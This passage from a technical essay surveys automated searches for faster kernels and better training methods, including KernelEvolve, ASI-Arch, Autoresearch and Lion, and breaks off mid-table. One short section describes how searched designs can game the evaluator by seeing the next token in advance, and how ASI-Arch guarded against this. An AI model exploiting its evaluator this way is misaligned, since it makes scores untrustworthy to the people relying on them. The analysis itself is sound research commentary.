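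KernelEvolve is also part of a larger system that runs experiments on ads models. Meta's *Ranking Engineer Agent (REA)* (2026) reports that three engineers used the system to propose improvements to eight models, which would previously have taken 16 engineers. This comparison covers the experiments, not kernel writing, and engineers still approve the plans and computing budgets.

### Why coverage may be worth more than speed

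On the older MTIA v2i chip, PyTorch lacked several operations that two of Meta's preprocessing operators need, so those operators had to run on the CPU. KernelEvolve wrote kernels that let them run on the MTIA chip instead. One kernel, which converts ID numbers into positions in a table, was up to four times as fast as running the operator on the CPU, though slower with small batches. On MTIA v3, which supports more operations, KernelEvolve sped up the same operator by at most 36%.

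These speedups matter less than being able to run the whole model on a cheaper chip. Hammond and colleagues cite a figure that MTIA costs 44% less than GPUs to own and run for recommendation models. Suppose a model costs $1 million a year to run on GPUs. Doubling the speed of a kernel that takes up 5% of its running time saves $25,000 a year. Writing the last missing kernel that lets the model move to MTIA could save up to $440,000 a year, even if that kernel is no faster than the GPU version.

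However, $440,000 a year would easily cover the cost of having a specialist write the missing kernel in eight weeks. Automatic search adds the most where Meta needs hundreds of kernels, each worth too little to justify weeks of an expert's time. It can also save time when a new chip arrives. TritorX can test its kernels on a simulator, so Meta can start developing them before the chip exists.

Andromeda is the main evidence against putting coverage first, because the model gained over 60% even though its kernels already existed and ran on well-supported Nvidia GPUs. Meta hasn't published the total savings from coverage or from speeding up existing kernels, so the argument for coverage is plausible but unproven.

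### What carries over to frontier language models

Kernel search probably yields larger gains on ranking models than on large language models. A typical late-stage ranking model at Meta performs 0.2 to 2 billion operations per request, while a language model with 32 billion parameters performs about 64 billion per word or word fragment. Ranking models also contain many irregular operations for which chip makers offer no library, while Nvidia and Google have spent years optimizing the large matrix products that dominate language model training. A 20% saving on an ads model therefore doesn't suggest a similar saving on a frontier language model.

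Some of Meta's newer ranking models use transformers and need around 80 billion operations per request, so the gap is narrowing. KernelEvolve also reports a 4.6-fold speedup for an attention operation in the Llama-3.1-8B language model. But it calls the operation "vanilla" attention, which suggests a plain version rather than an optimized one such as FlashAttention.

The argument for coverage is also weaker for frontier models. A company that trains a few very large models needs fewer different kernels, and a $100 million run easily justifies weeks of specialist work on each important kernel. Coverage would matter more if the company moved to a new chip or its researchers wanted to try many unusual designs.

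### Meta's evidence beside Google's

Meta gives outsiders much more to check than Google does for the Gemini kernel. The KernelEvolve paper names the chips, lists input shapes and running times, includes cases where Meta's kernels were slower, and prints the convolution kernel with its test scripts, so anyone with an H100 can time it. But Google reports the effect on the overall training time of its main language model, and Meta gives no equivalent figure. Meta reports two whole-model results, without the detailed timings it gives for single kernels.

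Meta has to test every new kernel, while Google's searches for block sizes and inlining rules needed less testing because they couldn't produce wrong results. In the inlining work by Chen and colleagues, for example, LLVM checks that inlining a function is legal before it uses the evolved heuristic to decide whether to do so.

Outside these two companies, the closest claim of production use is that Klarna doubled its training speed using Google's own service. The PyTorch team reports that KernelAgent's kernels were on average 1.56 times as fast as compiled PyTorch, but the tests used KernelBench's 100 single-operation tasks rather than a company's models.

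Neither Google nor Meta has published an independent measurement of its savings or the full cost of its searches. The KernelEvolve team lists measuring language model use per kernel as future work. Search costs are unlikely to cancel out the savings. If each of the convolution search's 300 steps cost $1, 1,000 such searches would cost $300,000, far less than 40 years of an engineer's salary.

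## Searches that change the learning method itself

A better loss, architecture, optimizer or set of training settings improves algorithmic efficiency rather than hardware efficiency. The possible savings are larger than with kernels, because a better method can shorten the whole run, while Gemini's kernel took up only about 5% of its training run. Since 2025, several groups have used code evolution or coding agents to search for better methods on small models. Some of the results held up on larger models, though these were still far below frontier scale.

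### What it costs to score one candidate

Scoring a training method takes far longer than timing a kernel because it requires training a model. Novikov and colleagues consider 100 compute-hours per candidate feasible. At that rate, a search with 2,000 candidates would take 200,000 compute-hours, or $1 million at an assumed $5 per compute-hour.

Even 100 hours on an H100 GPU is too little to train a large model. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or word fragment). An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.4 × 10²⁰ operations in 100 hours, enough to train a 1.3-billion-parameter model on 18 billion tokens. Training a 100-billion-parameter model on 10 trillion tokens would take 4.2 million hours, and testing 2,000 candidates at that size would take 8.4 billion hours. The search therefore has to use small models and can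 test only a few finalists at a larger size.

A search that scores only quality can also produce a slow method. In *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) evolved learning methods for scientific problems, with a limit of 30 minutes on one GPU. Their new method for predicting the progression of Parkinson's disease scored 12% better than the original but took 22 minutes to run instead of 1.3.

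### ShinkaEvolve: a loss for mixture-of-experts models

Many leading language models are mixtures of experts. An ordinary model sends every token through the same large blocks of parameters. A mixture-of-experts model replaces these blocks with many smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. The model can then have many parameters without using all of them for every token, which makes it cheaper to train and run.

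The router may start sending nearly all tokens to a few experts. Those experts improve, so the router sends them even more tokens, and the others learn almost nothing. Engineers counter this with a load-balancing loss, a penalty for uneven use that they add to the model's prediction error. A penalty that is too strong keeps the experts from specializing.

*ShinkaEvolve* (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, September 2025) used code evolution to look for a better penalty. Sakana AI's open-source system has islands and an archive of scored programs much like AlphaEvolve's, and is designed to need few candidates. Before testing a program, it compares the code with earlier programs and rejects near-copies. It also learns during the search which of several language models supplies the most useful edits.

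Lange and colleagues tested each candidate penalty by training a model with 556 million parameters, 82 million of them active for any one token, on 2 billion tokens. The score combined the final prediction error with a measure of how unevenly the router used its 64 experts. They stopped after 30 candidates because of the cost of training. By the rule of thumb above, each run would take about 40 minutes on an H100, and probably longer in practice.

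The search started from a penalty that developers have used to train some of the most popular open models. For each layer, it is

N × sum over experts of (f × P),

where N is the number of experts, f is the share of tokens that an expert receives, and P is the average probability that the router assigns to it. ShinkaEvolve kept this penalty and added a second one:

0.1 × s × sum over experts of max(0, τ − f), with τ = 0.064/N.

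The second penalty is zero unless some expert receives less than 6.4% of an equal share. The factor s rises from 0.5 to 1.5 as the router concentrates on fewer experts.

Suppose one of 64 experts receives no tokens and the other 63 share them equally. The idle expert barely raises the old penalty, from 1 for a perfect balance to 64/63, or about 1.016. The new penalty comes only from the idle expert, but it is tiny, about 0.00005 in this example, and can never exceed 0.0096.

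Lange and colleagues then trained a model with 2.7 billion parameters on nearly 30 billion tokens, using three weights for the penalty. They report that the new version consistently did better than the old one on prediction error and seven benchmarks, and that its advantage grew with the weight. Their main text plots these gains without giving numbers, so it is hard to estimate how much training the gains would save. Because the added term is so small, it would also take repeated runs to show that the improvement wasn't luck.

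### ASI-Arch: 1,773 attempts at linear attention

Standard attention compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a passage roughly quadruples the work. Linear attention keeps a memory of fixed size and updates it after each token, so doubling the length only doubles the work. A fixed memory can't hold everything, so researchers have proposed many rules for what to store and erase. DeltaNet, for example, checks what its memory already returns and stores only the correction.

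ASI-Arch searched for improvements on DeltaNet. The paper first appeared in July 2025 with "AlphaGo moment" in its title, a reference to the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players. The revised version by Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) has a more sober title, *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*.

ASI-Arch combines evolution with agents. It keeps a pool of the 50 best designs, picks a parent from the top ten and shows the language model four others for reference. Separate agents write the code, fix errors and analyse the results, with help from notes on about 100 research papers. A design's score is the average of its improvement in prediction error, its improvement on benchmarks, and a language model's grade for qualities such as novelty and elegance.

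The search narrowed the field in three stages:

| Stage | Parameters | Training tokens | Designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | 20 million | 1 billion | 1,773 tested, of which 1,350 passed |
| First check | 340 million | 1 billion | About 150 tested, of which 105 counted as state of the art |
| Final check | 1.3 billion | 15 billion | 5 tested |

The first stage took about 10,000 GPU-hours, or between five and six per candidate, and the whole project took about 20,000. In the final check, the best design averaged 52.01% over 14 benchmarks. DeltaNet averaged 51.04%, and Mamba2, a strong design by human researchers, averaged 51.38%. The other four finalists beat DeltaNet by 0.07 to 0.75 points.

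The gains held at 1.3 billion parameters, but they were small and partly reflect the choice of tests. Across the five finalists, the average gain was 0.77 points on benchmarks that had guided the search and only 0.29 on six new ones. A single benchmark can also shift the average considerably. Gated DeltaNet, a human-designed successor to DeltaNet, scored 6.6 points below DeltaNet on the BoolQ benchmark, which lowered its average by almost half a point.

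Speed is the bigger problem for training costs. Xu and colleagues found that the finalists processed 18% to 32% fewer tokens per second than DeltaNet during training, so training them on the same number of tokens takes 21% to 48% longer. They consider these speeds to be in the same practical range, but their benchmark comparison gave every model the same number of tokens rather than the same training time. DeltaNet might have caught up with equal time. ASI-Arch therefore found designs that learn slightly more per token, but Xu and colleagues did not show that these designs make training cheaper.

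The number of discoveries is also less impressive than it sounds. Xu and colleagues emphasize that it grew almost linearly with the number of experiments, but that happens whenever a fixed fraction of candidates passes a fixed threshold, and 76% of the designs passed the first threshold. The linear growth doesn't show that later discoveries built on earlier ones to reach ever better results.

ASI-Arch did guard well against one way of exploiting the evaluator. A language model learns by predicting the next token, and a faulty design can give it access to that token in advance, which makes its error fall sharply. ASI-Arch therefore rejected any design whose error was more than 10% below DeltaNet's. In the first check, it also changed later tokens and verified that the model's processing of earlier ones stayed the same.

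### A smaller search with a stronger model

The strongest search of this kind from late 2026 tested far fewer designs and controlled the cost better. In *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures*, Liu, An and colleagues (2026) set up a team of 16 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Each agent received notes on a different field, such as Bayesian filtering or streaming algorithms, and kept a private record of its work. A scheduler chose which agent could propose the next experiment, favouring those whose ideas had recently worked but also giving the others some chances.

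The scheduler selects researchers rather than programs, which distinguishes this method from standard code evolution. An agent can also return to a failed idea, whereas a simple loop would keep each improvement and discard the rest. One intermediate design had a lower prediction error but did worse on reasoning and retrieval, and another agent used that result to work out the final version.

The team made 80 proposals, and 63 of them reached training, each with 150 million parameters. Liu and colleagues gave every design the same total number of operations, so designs that needed more operations per token trained on fewer tokens. They also required each training step to take less than 1.2 times as long as that of the baseline, Gated DeltaNet-2, a human-designed layer from 2026. The comparison models included none of ASI-Arch's 105 designs, which suggests that those designs had not become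 standard a year later.

The best new design, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a second, simpler memory to the baseline. This memory is a single vector that gives the same information in response to every query. It learns first, and the main memory then stores whatever error remains. Liu and colleagues trained this design again with 1.3 billion parameters on 87 billion tokens. The table gives its gain over the baseline at each stage:

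| | Quick tests, 150 million | Full tests, 150 million | Full tests, 1.3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieving facts hidden in a text | +21.1 points | +4.0 points | +0.4 points |
| Common-sense reasoning | +0.2 points | −0.3 points | +1.9 points |
| Perplexity on WikiText | Not given separately | 3.1% lower | 1.9% lower |

Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. The new design did better on every measure at the larger size, but its advantage in retrieval, the most striking result during the search, had almost disappeared. Part of the drop between the first two columns comes from a change in the test, since the quick version didn't require the model to write out an answer, but that can't explain the drop between the last two.

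These gains, unlike ASI-Arch's, come at equal computation. By the rule of thumb, one candidate took about 9 H100-hours and all 63 took around 540, while the final check of the winner alone took almost 480. This shows why a search can run so few large tests.

Liu and colleagues also ran a search that scored designs only on how well they predicted text. The winning design had a much lower perplexity on LAMBADA, one of the two text sets used for scoring, but did worse on reasoning, retrieval and even WikiText, the other text set. A single measure of prediction error is therefore a risky target, although it takes the least compute and many searches rely on it.

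### Autoresearch: an agent and one training script

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released Autoresearch in March 2026. In it, a coding agent edits a training script of about 630 lines, trains a small language model on one GPU for five minutes, and checks the model's prediction error on text held back from training. If the error has fallen, the agent keeps the edit. Otherwise it restores the old version and tries something else. *Goal-Persistent Coding Agents as Scientific Performance Engineers* (2026) describes this as a minimal form of autonomous research that can run unattended overnight.

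Autoresearch doesn't keep a population of programs, so it isn't code evolution in the sense used here. It always works from the current best script, and an idea that doesn't help immediately is lost unless the agent tries it again.

In one series, the agent ran 83 experiments and kept 15 changes, according to *Karpathy just turned one GPU into a research lab* from Garry's List. Most of these changes adjusted existing settings. For example, the agent halved the batch size, raised some learning rates (which control the size of each parameter adjustment) and shortened the stretch of text that some attention layers can see.

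Karpathy then let the agent work for about two days on a 12-layer version of nanochat, his own small language model project. It tried roughly 700 changes and found about 20 that helped, as gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) recounts. Together, these 20 or so changes cut the "time to GPT-2" for a 24-layer version by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

Time to GPT-2 is how long eight H100s take to train a model that outscores GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, on a set of 22 tests. OpenAI trained the original in 168 hours on 32 of Google's TPUs, according to nanochat's *Leaderboard*. RepoPilot's summary of nanochat's code lists two leaderboard entries marked "autoresearch" and gives the latest time as 1.65 hours, on 14 March 2026. That time probably belongs to the second autoresearch entry.

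The 11% was measured on a complete training run of a larger model, so it is more useful than a benchmark score for estimating training costs. Karpathy had also tuned the code himself for months. adlrocha's *Auto-research* reports that the agent found one group of parameters, the value embeddings, with no regularization to restrain their growth. An ordinary program for tuning settings would have missed this unless somebody had already made it a setting, though it could have found many of the other changes.

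Agents in similar loops have since worked on other small training tasks. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) divides the work among several specialist agents and covers three tasks, including training the 12-layer nanochat model. In one run, the systems agent found that the attention software was slowing training. When the score depends on running time, a search can improve both hardware efficiency and algorithmic efficiency, and the final result doesn't show how much each contributed.

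### Can agents rediscover what people found?

A new training trick is hard to judge because nobody knows how good the best possible one would be. The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark avoids this problem by testing whether agents can reproduce improvements that people have already made. It builds on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small model to a fixed prediction error on eight H100s as quickly as possible. Between June 2024 and May 2025, contestants cut the time from 45 minutes to under 3 minutes.

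Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned the series of records into 19 tasks. An agent receives the code of one record and tries to match the next. Its score is

(old record's time − agent's time) / (old record's time − new record's time).

If people cut the time from 10 minutes to 8 and the agent reaches 9.5, for example, it recovers 25% of the speedup.

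Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% on average. With pseudocode, a text description and a short paper explaining each improvement, the best agent recovered 46%. Zhao and colleagues also had this agent build on its own code instead of starting each task from the human record. It recovered about 60% of the first improvement, 20% of the second and none of the third. Small shortcomings in one step apparently made the next step harder, which could limit a search that depends on accumulating gains.

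These results are for models from early 2025, such as o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so they are weak evidence about current ones. The tests covered evolutionary-style tree searches as well as simple repeated attempts, and all did poorly without hints. By 2026, the company Prime Intellect had agents working on the speedrun itself, trying new combinations of optimizers and schedules without human help. Anthropic also tests its models on speeding up a small model's training code. Results from the open contest and the benchmark aren't directly comparable. The older records are public, so newer models may have seen the answers to the benchmark's tasks during training.

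### Picking winners from noisy scores

Training the same model twice gives slightly different results, because the starting parameters are random and the data may come in a different order. A search can therefore pick a learning method that scored well by luck, just as a kernel search can pick a kernel because of a lucky timing.

In a keep-or-discard loop, useless changes pile up this way. Suppose that none of the 83 changes in Karpathy's first series had any effect, so that every score was a random draw around the same value. The first change would beat the original half the time, the second would beat both earlier scores a third of the time, and so on. The loop would keep about

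1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/84 ≈ 4

useless changes. With 700 changes, it would keep about 6. The agent actually kept 15 and about 20, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation, but some of the kept changes may well do nothing.

Some components of a method found by search may even do harm. Prime Intellect removed components from its agents' results one at a time to see which were needed. The most thorough round of these checks, which also readjusted some settings, improved the record by about 20 training steps, because some of the components had been making it worse. The checks made up only about 5% of all the runs.

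Repeating every experiment would take much more compute. Suppose that scores vary by 0.3% between identical runs and a change improves them by 0.1%. To measure that gain with a standard error of half its size, a researcher would need 72 runs with the change and 72 without it. At 100 compute-hours each, those 144 training runs would take 14,400 compute-hours, whereas 144 timings of a kernel take seconds or minutes.

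Searching with single runs and retesting only the winners takes less compute. Testing all the kept changes together on a larger model, as Karpathy did, also shows whether they work in combination, but not which ones matter. In an evolutionary search, it is also important to retest the parent programs, because one with a lucky score can otherwise stay in the database and misdirect many later edits.

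### Why a gain may disappear at scale

All four searches passed a test on a larger model, but the tests differ in how far they went. The third column gives a rough estimate of how much more computation the larger test took than one run in the search:

| Search | Method | Increase in computation | What happened to the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve's loss | Evolution | About 70 times | Survived; size given only in plots |
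| ASI-Arch | Evolution with agents | About 1,000 times | Survived, but the designs train more slowly |
| Context-First DeltaNet | Team of agents | About 56 times | Survived; retrieval gain nearly vanished |
| Autoresearch | Keep or discard | Not reported | Survived as an 11% saving in time |

The remaining gap in scale to a large model is much greater. The hypothetical run with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens would take nearly 9,000 times as much computation as the final test of Context-First DeltaNet, and about 50,000 times as much as ASI-Arch's final test.

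A gain found in short runs on a small model can shrink in longer runs or on larger models, partly because the best settings change with the length of the run. Karpathy's agent cut the batch size from 524,000 tokens to 262,000, which allowed more steps in a five-minute run, while an earlier entry on the full-length leaderboard had raised it to about a million. A change can also speed up only the early part of training, or help a small model with something that a larger one learns anyway.

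Even a test at 1,000 times the computation may not be enough to reveal this. In an invented example, let C be the amount of computation relative to the small test, and suppose that the avoidable part of the prediction error is C^−0.100 with the old method and 0.95 × C^−0.095 with the new one. The new method is 5% better in the small test and still 1.7% better at 1,000 times the computation, so it passes. Beyond about 28,000 times, it is worse than the old method. Researchers therefore need to test at several sizes and check whether the gain is shrinking.

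Some project rules make transfer more likely. In nanochat, the number of layers alone determines the model's width, learning rates and length of training, so a change found at one size carries over to others by a fixed rule. Under the leaderboard's instructions, as published on Mintlify, improvements must work across model sizes, and contestants should also report the prediction error because the score used for the GPT-2 comparison can be noisy.

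Small experiments can lead to methods that work on large models. Contestants in the NanoGPT speedrun developed an optimizer called Muon on a model with 124 million parameters, and Zhao and colleagues cite later studies in which it helped train much larger ones. But people, rather than an automatic search, discovered Muon, and the speedrun also produced many tricks that nobody has shown to work on large models. Earlier automatic searches, such as the one that found Google's Lion optimizer in 2023, also had to deal with the problem that methods found on small models may not work on large ones.

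### No public case in a frontier model

There is no public evidence that a frontier model was trained with anything these searches found. The largest models in the published tests have 2.7 billion parameters. Google's 1% saving on Gemini came from a kernel, not from a change to the learning method. Klarna's doubled training speed is the closest to a production case, but it was for a payment model, not a frontier language model, and may have come partly from changes to the model itself.

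Such a case may exist without public evidence. AI companies keep most of their training methods secret, and a better loss or optimizer would be worth more to them unpublished. They can also afford to test larger models than the university groups behind ASI-Arch and Context-First DeltaNet can. To settle the question, a company would have to publish a comparison of the old and new methods at several model sizes, using the same amount of computation for each, and state which of its released models used the new method.

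## Whether these were the first searches of their kind

Google has used the result of an automatic code search in Gemini's training, but it does not claim that AlphaEvolve and its successors were the first automatic searches over open-ended machine learning code at frontier scale. Novikov and colleagues make the narrower claim that the faster kernel is "a novel instance" of Gemini optimizing its own training. They also credit earlier projects that combined language models with evolution, including searches for new neural network designs.

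The broad claim combines three conditions:

1. The search covers general code, not just a fixed set of options.
2. The code it improves is machine learning code.
3. A company uses the result in a frontier training run.

Several searches between 2018 and 2023 met one or two of these conditions.

### AutoTVM and Ansor: searching for faster kernels

Novikov and colleagues trace automatic searches for faster programs back to the 1980s. Scientific computing libraries such as ATLAS and FFTW have long tuned themselves by timing many variants of their own code.

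*Learning to Optimize Tensor Programs* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to neural networks with a system called AutoTVM. An engineer specifies what an operation computes and which choices are open, such as how to tile each loop, what order to run the loops in and what to keep in the GPU's fast memory. A single GPU operation can have billions of combinations. Compiling and timing one takes a few seconds, so at three seconds each, a billion would take 95 years. AutoTVM therefore trains a small statistical model to predict which combinations will be fast, times only the most promising ones, and uses those timings to improve the model. With AutoTVM, neural networks ran 1.2 to 3.8 times as fast as in existing software. Many of the tests used ResNet-18, a small image-recognition network, and measured how fast it ran after training.

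AutoTVM needs a handwritten template for each type of operation. *Ansor* (Zheng, Jia and colleagues, 2020) reports that the open-source compiler TVM contained more than 15,000 lines of these templates. The Ansor system replaces them with a few general rules, such as tiling a loop or merging an operation with the next one. It uses these rules to outline programs, fills in the details at random, and improves the results by mutation and crossover, which combines parts of two programs. Ansor was therefore evolving programs for machine learning five years before AlphaEvolve, though without a language model. It beat the best earlier systems by up to 3.8 times on an Intel CPU and up to 1.7 times on an Nvidia GPU.

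According to *MetaTune* (2021), Ansor needs 300 to 6,000 timings on real hardware at each level of its search. At three seconds each, 6,000 timings take five hours. Researchers are still trying to reduce the time this takes, as *Toward Compiler World Models* (2026) does for AutoScheduler, the version of Ansor in TVM.

Both systems can only find programs that their templates or rules allow. Che and Peng point out that such tuners work well when engineers know in advance which settings matter, but less well when a faster kernel needs a different structure. For example, no choice of block sizes turns ordinary attention into FlashAttention.

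Engineers already used automatic tuning to choose block sizes, so it may well have been used in frontier training runs before AlphaEvolve was. But Novikov and colleagues don't name a training run that relied on such tuning.

### AutoML-Zero: learning algorithms from basic operations

Searches for better learning methods also go back to at least 1994, when Bengio and colleagues evolved a learning rule for a four-neuron network using only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Later searches usually assembled networks from layers that experts had designed.

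Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) removed most of this human input in *AutoML-Zero*. Each candidate was a program with three functions, which set up the variables, made a prediction, and learned from the correct answer. Each line applied one of 65 basic operations to numbers, vectors or matrices. The researchers chose these operations from what people typically learn by the end of high school. The search started with empty programs and changed them at random.

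Almost all such programs are useless. Even for linear regression, one of the simplest learning problems, only about one random program in 10 million did as well as the standard method. Each test therefore had to use very little computation. In the main experiments, candidates learned to distinguish two kinds of small images, after a random projection had reduced each image to between 8 and 256 numbers. One processor core could test 2,000 to 10,000 candidates per second. An experiment ran for five days on 10,000 cores, or 1.2 million core-hours.

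The search rediscovered neural networks and the standard way of training them. Its best algorithm classified 84.1% of the test images correctly, compared with 82.2% for a simple two-layer network on which Real and colleagues had spent the same total computation. It also found a standard trick for faster training, a learning rate that falls over time. All 30 searches found this trick when candidates could make only 10 passes over the training data, but only 3 of 30 did when candidates could make 100.

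But the programs had no loops and handled one example at a time. They could not express convolution or batch normalization, which the leading image models relied on. Real and colleagues call their results "preliminary successes", and the algorithms they found were far too simple to train a large model.

### Lion: a learning rule that reached production

Three years later, another Google team, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), ran a narrower search that evolved only the optimizer, and found one the company could use. *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms* describes the search, which started from AdamW and changed it at random, using 45 mathematical functions. The team also tried allowing loops, conditions and new functions, but dropped them because they didn't improve the results.

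The search led to an optimizer called Lion. For each parameter, let *g* be the gradient, which measures how the error changes with that parameter, and let *m* be a running average of past gradients. Apart from a pull towards zero like AdamW's, Lion moves the parameter by a fixed amount in the direction opposite to

sign(0.9*m* + 0.1*g*),

and then replaces *m* with 0.99*m* + 0.01*g*. The step is equally large whether the expression in brackets is 0.003 or 3. AdamW keeps two running averages per parameter and Lion keeps one, which saves memory. In one case, an image model that needed at least 16 TPUs with AdamW needed only 8 with Lion.

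The search scored each candidate by training a small model for up to 20 minutes on one TPU. Each search took about three days on 100 TPUs and tested 20,000 to 30,000 programs. Together, the searches took about 3,000 TPU-days. Many programs eventually improved on the small task while getting worse on a larger one, so Chen and colleagues retested promising programs on tasks 10 and then 100 times as large. They also simplified the winning program by hand, removing three functions that turned out not to matter.

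Lion cut the computation for pre-training an image model by a factor of up to five, and the number of steps for training an image generator by a factor of 2.3. On a collection of books, a language model with 731 million parameters trained twice as fast with Lion as with AdamW. But the gain largely disappeared in the test closest to a frontier language model. There, a model with 7.5 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens, had no lower prediction error with Lion than with Adafactor, a standard optimizer. Its benchmark averages were only about half a point higher with Lion, and Chen and colleagues consider prediction error arguably the more reliable measure.

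By the usual rule of thumb, that test took about 20 times as much computation as the final test of Context-First DeltaNet in 2026. It was still well below the frontier scale of its time. A Google language model with 62 billion parameters, which another team used in a search published the same month, had taken about 36 times as much computation to train as that test used.

Google deployed Lion in the model that predicts which search ads people will click on. Chen and colleagues also used it to train BASIC-L, a large image-and-text model. BASIC-L scored 88.3% on ImageNet, a standard image-recognition test, without any training specific to that test. This was two points above the previous best. Anyone who counts leading image models as frontier models could therefore argue that an automatic search, though not one over general code, had already contributed to a frontier training run in 2023.

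### EvoPrompting: a language model edits network code

General code became much easier to search once a language model could write the edits. In 2022, Lehman and colleagues had a language model edit Python programs that control simulated robots. Chen, Dohan and So then used a 62-billion-parameter Google model to evolve the Python code of neural networks. Their paper, *EvoPrompting*, appeared in February 2023, more than two years before AlphaEvolve.

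In each prompt, Chen and colleagues gave the language model the code, sizes and accuracies of two earlier networks and asked for a network with 90% of the smaller one's size and 102% of the higher accuracy. They based the score on size multiplied by error, where lower was better, so a tiny network could score well even if it was useless. On a task with ten classes, a network with 10 parameters that guesses at random has an error of 90% and a product of 9, while a useful network with 5,000 parameters and an error of 10% has a product of 500. They therefore discarded any network whose error exceeded a set limit.

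A search generated 1,600 candidates and trained each valid new one on a single GPU for 2,000 to 8,000 steps. The goal of one set of experiments was to find networks that imitate classical algorithms, such as sorting. The new designs beat the best existing network on 21 of 30 of these tasks. For bubble sort, accuracy rose from 67.7% to 88.9%. But the networks in the main results had only about 260,000 to 700,000 parameters, and doing well on these tasks doesn't show that a design would make a large language model cheaper to train.

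EvoPrompting met the conditions of general code and machine learning, but at a tiny scale. It needed far fewer candidates than AutoML-Zero, which reports evaluating trillions. This comparison exaggerates the language model's contribution, because EvoPrompting started from good networks, while AutoML-Zero started from empty programs.

### What AlphaEvolve added in 2025

The table compares these searches with the one on Gemini's kernel. "Scale of test" refers to one candidate during the search.

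| System | Year | What could change | Scale of test | Scale of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoTVM | 2018 | Tiling, loop order and other listed options | A few seconds on one chip | Open-source compiler |
| Ansor | 2020 | Programs built from a few fixed rules | A few seconds on one chip | Open-source compiler |
| AutoML-Zero | 2020 | Whole learning algorithms, from 65 operations | Less than a millisecond on one CPU core | No known production use |
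| Lion search | 2023 | The optimizer, from 45 functions | Up to 20 minutes on one TPU | Google's model for search ads |
| EvoPrompting | 2023 | Python code of a neural network | Up to 8,000 training steps on one GPU | No known production use |
| AlphaEvolve, Gemini kernel | 2025 | Code that chooses block sizes | Kernel timings on TPUs | Gemini's training |

AlphaEvolve can edit general code, but in the Gemini search it could change only the heuristic that chose block sizes. The heuristic could contain loops, conditions and special cases, which the Lion search had left out, but it could return only block sizes. AutoTVM had already searched for good block sizes in 2018.

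AlphaEvolve's heuristic works for any input shape, whereas *TVM* (2018) describes tuning each operation for one specific shape. That is an advance on ordinary tuning, but it is much narrower than a search over all of Gemini's training code.

It is also debatable whether the target was machine learning, since block sizes affect only the speed of training, whereas AutoML-Zero, EvoPrompting and the Lion search all changed the learning method or the network itself. "At frontier scale" describes only where Google used the heuristic, and the search timed a single kernel.

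### A strong and a weak reading of "first"

To be the first of its kind in a strong sense, a search would have to explore general code for the learning method itself, and a company would have to train a frontier model with the result. The evidence doesn't show that AlphaEvolve or any other published search has met both conditions. Lion comes closest among the learning methods, and its tests were larger than those in the published academic searches since 2025. It falls short because its search was limited to 45 functions, without loops or conditions, rather than general code, and because its known production use is in an ads model.

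A weak reading requires only that a system able to edit general code improved some part of the software in a frontier training run. AlphaEvolve's heuristic meets this standard, and none of the five earlier searches does. On this reading, though, AlphaEvolve gets credit for being able to edit code that Google didn't let it change. All the evidence comes from Google, and other AI companies may have done something similar earlier without publishing it. AlphaEvolve is therefore best described as the first publicly reported case in the weak sense.

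Google's narrower claim, that Gemini helped optimize its own training, is easier to defend. The searches behind AutoTVM, Ansor, AutoML-Zero and Lion didn't use a language model to write code, and EvoPrompting's language model designed small networks rather than improving its own training. But the claim depends on the search being automatic, because programmers were already using language models to write code before 2025. A model may have contributed to its successor's training code earlier, with a person choosing which suggestions to keep.

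## How much of the gain comes from evolution

The results of code evolution depend on the evolutionary loop, but also on the language model that writes the edits, the evaluator that scores them and the people who framed the problem. To measure what the loop contributes, researchers remove it, keep everything else the same and have the model make many independent attempts. On many problems, these attempts do almost as well as evolution. Evolution helps more when improvements build on one another, as they often do in kernels. But on kernels, coding agents that plan and test their own changes have recently outperformed fixed loops like AlphaEvolve's.

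### What AlphaEvolve's developers tested

Novikov and colleagues removed parts of AlphaEvolve one at a time and compared each reduced version with the full system at the same computing budget. They tested the versions on two mathematical problems, finding ways to multiply small matrices with fewer multiplications and the kissing number problem, which asks how many spheres of equal size can touch a central one without overlapping.

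| Part removed | What the reduced version did | Matrix multiplication | Kissing numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | Always edited the original program | Worse | Worse |
| Context | Left background on the problem out of the prompt | Worse | Worse |
| Large model | Used a single small model | Worse | Not tested |
| Evolved prompts | Stopped rewriting its own instructions | Worse | Not tested |
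| Full-file editing | Changed only the loss function | Worse | Not tested |

Removing any of the tested parts made the results worse. But Novikov and colleagues published only curves, averaged over several targets and three random starts, so it is hard to quantify how much each part contributes.

The version without evolution was at a clear disadvantage on the matrix problem. AlphaEvolve's best program took 15 successive mutations, and a model that always starts from the original program would have to make all those changes in one reply. The test therefore shows that building on earlier programs helps, but the developers didn't try a simpler loop that keeps editing the best program so far, so it's unclear whether AlphaEvolve needs islands or a MAP-Elites grid.

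They also ran none of these tests on kernels. Many separate attempts at Gemini's tiling heuristic might have produced an equally good one, but Google hasn't published such a comparison.

### Sampling with the same budget

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) compares established systems with two much simpler methods. In independent sampling, the language model answers the same prompt many times and the researcher keeps the best program. In conditioned sampling, the model writes a batch of programs, is given a random sample of those that ran, and writes another batch. This method reuses earlier programs but doesn't favour the better ones, so it lacks evolution's selection step.

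The table shows how often each simple method did at least as well as the established system:

| Task | Budget per problem | Established system | Independent sampling | Conditioned sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems from the AlphaEvolve paper | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
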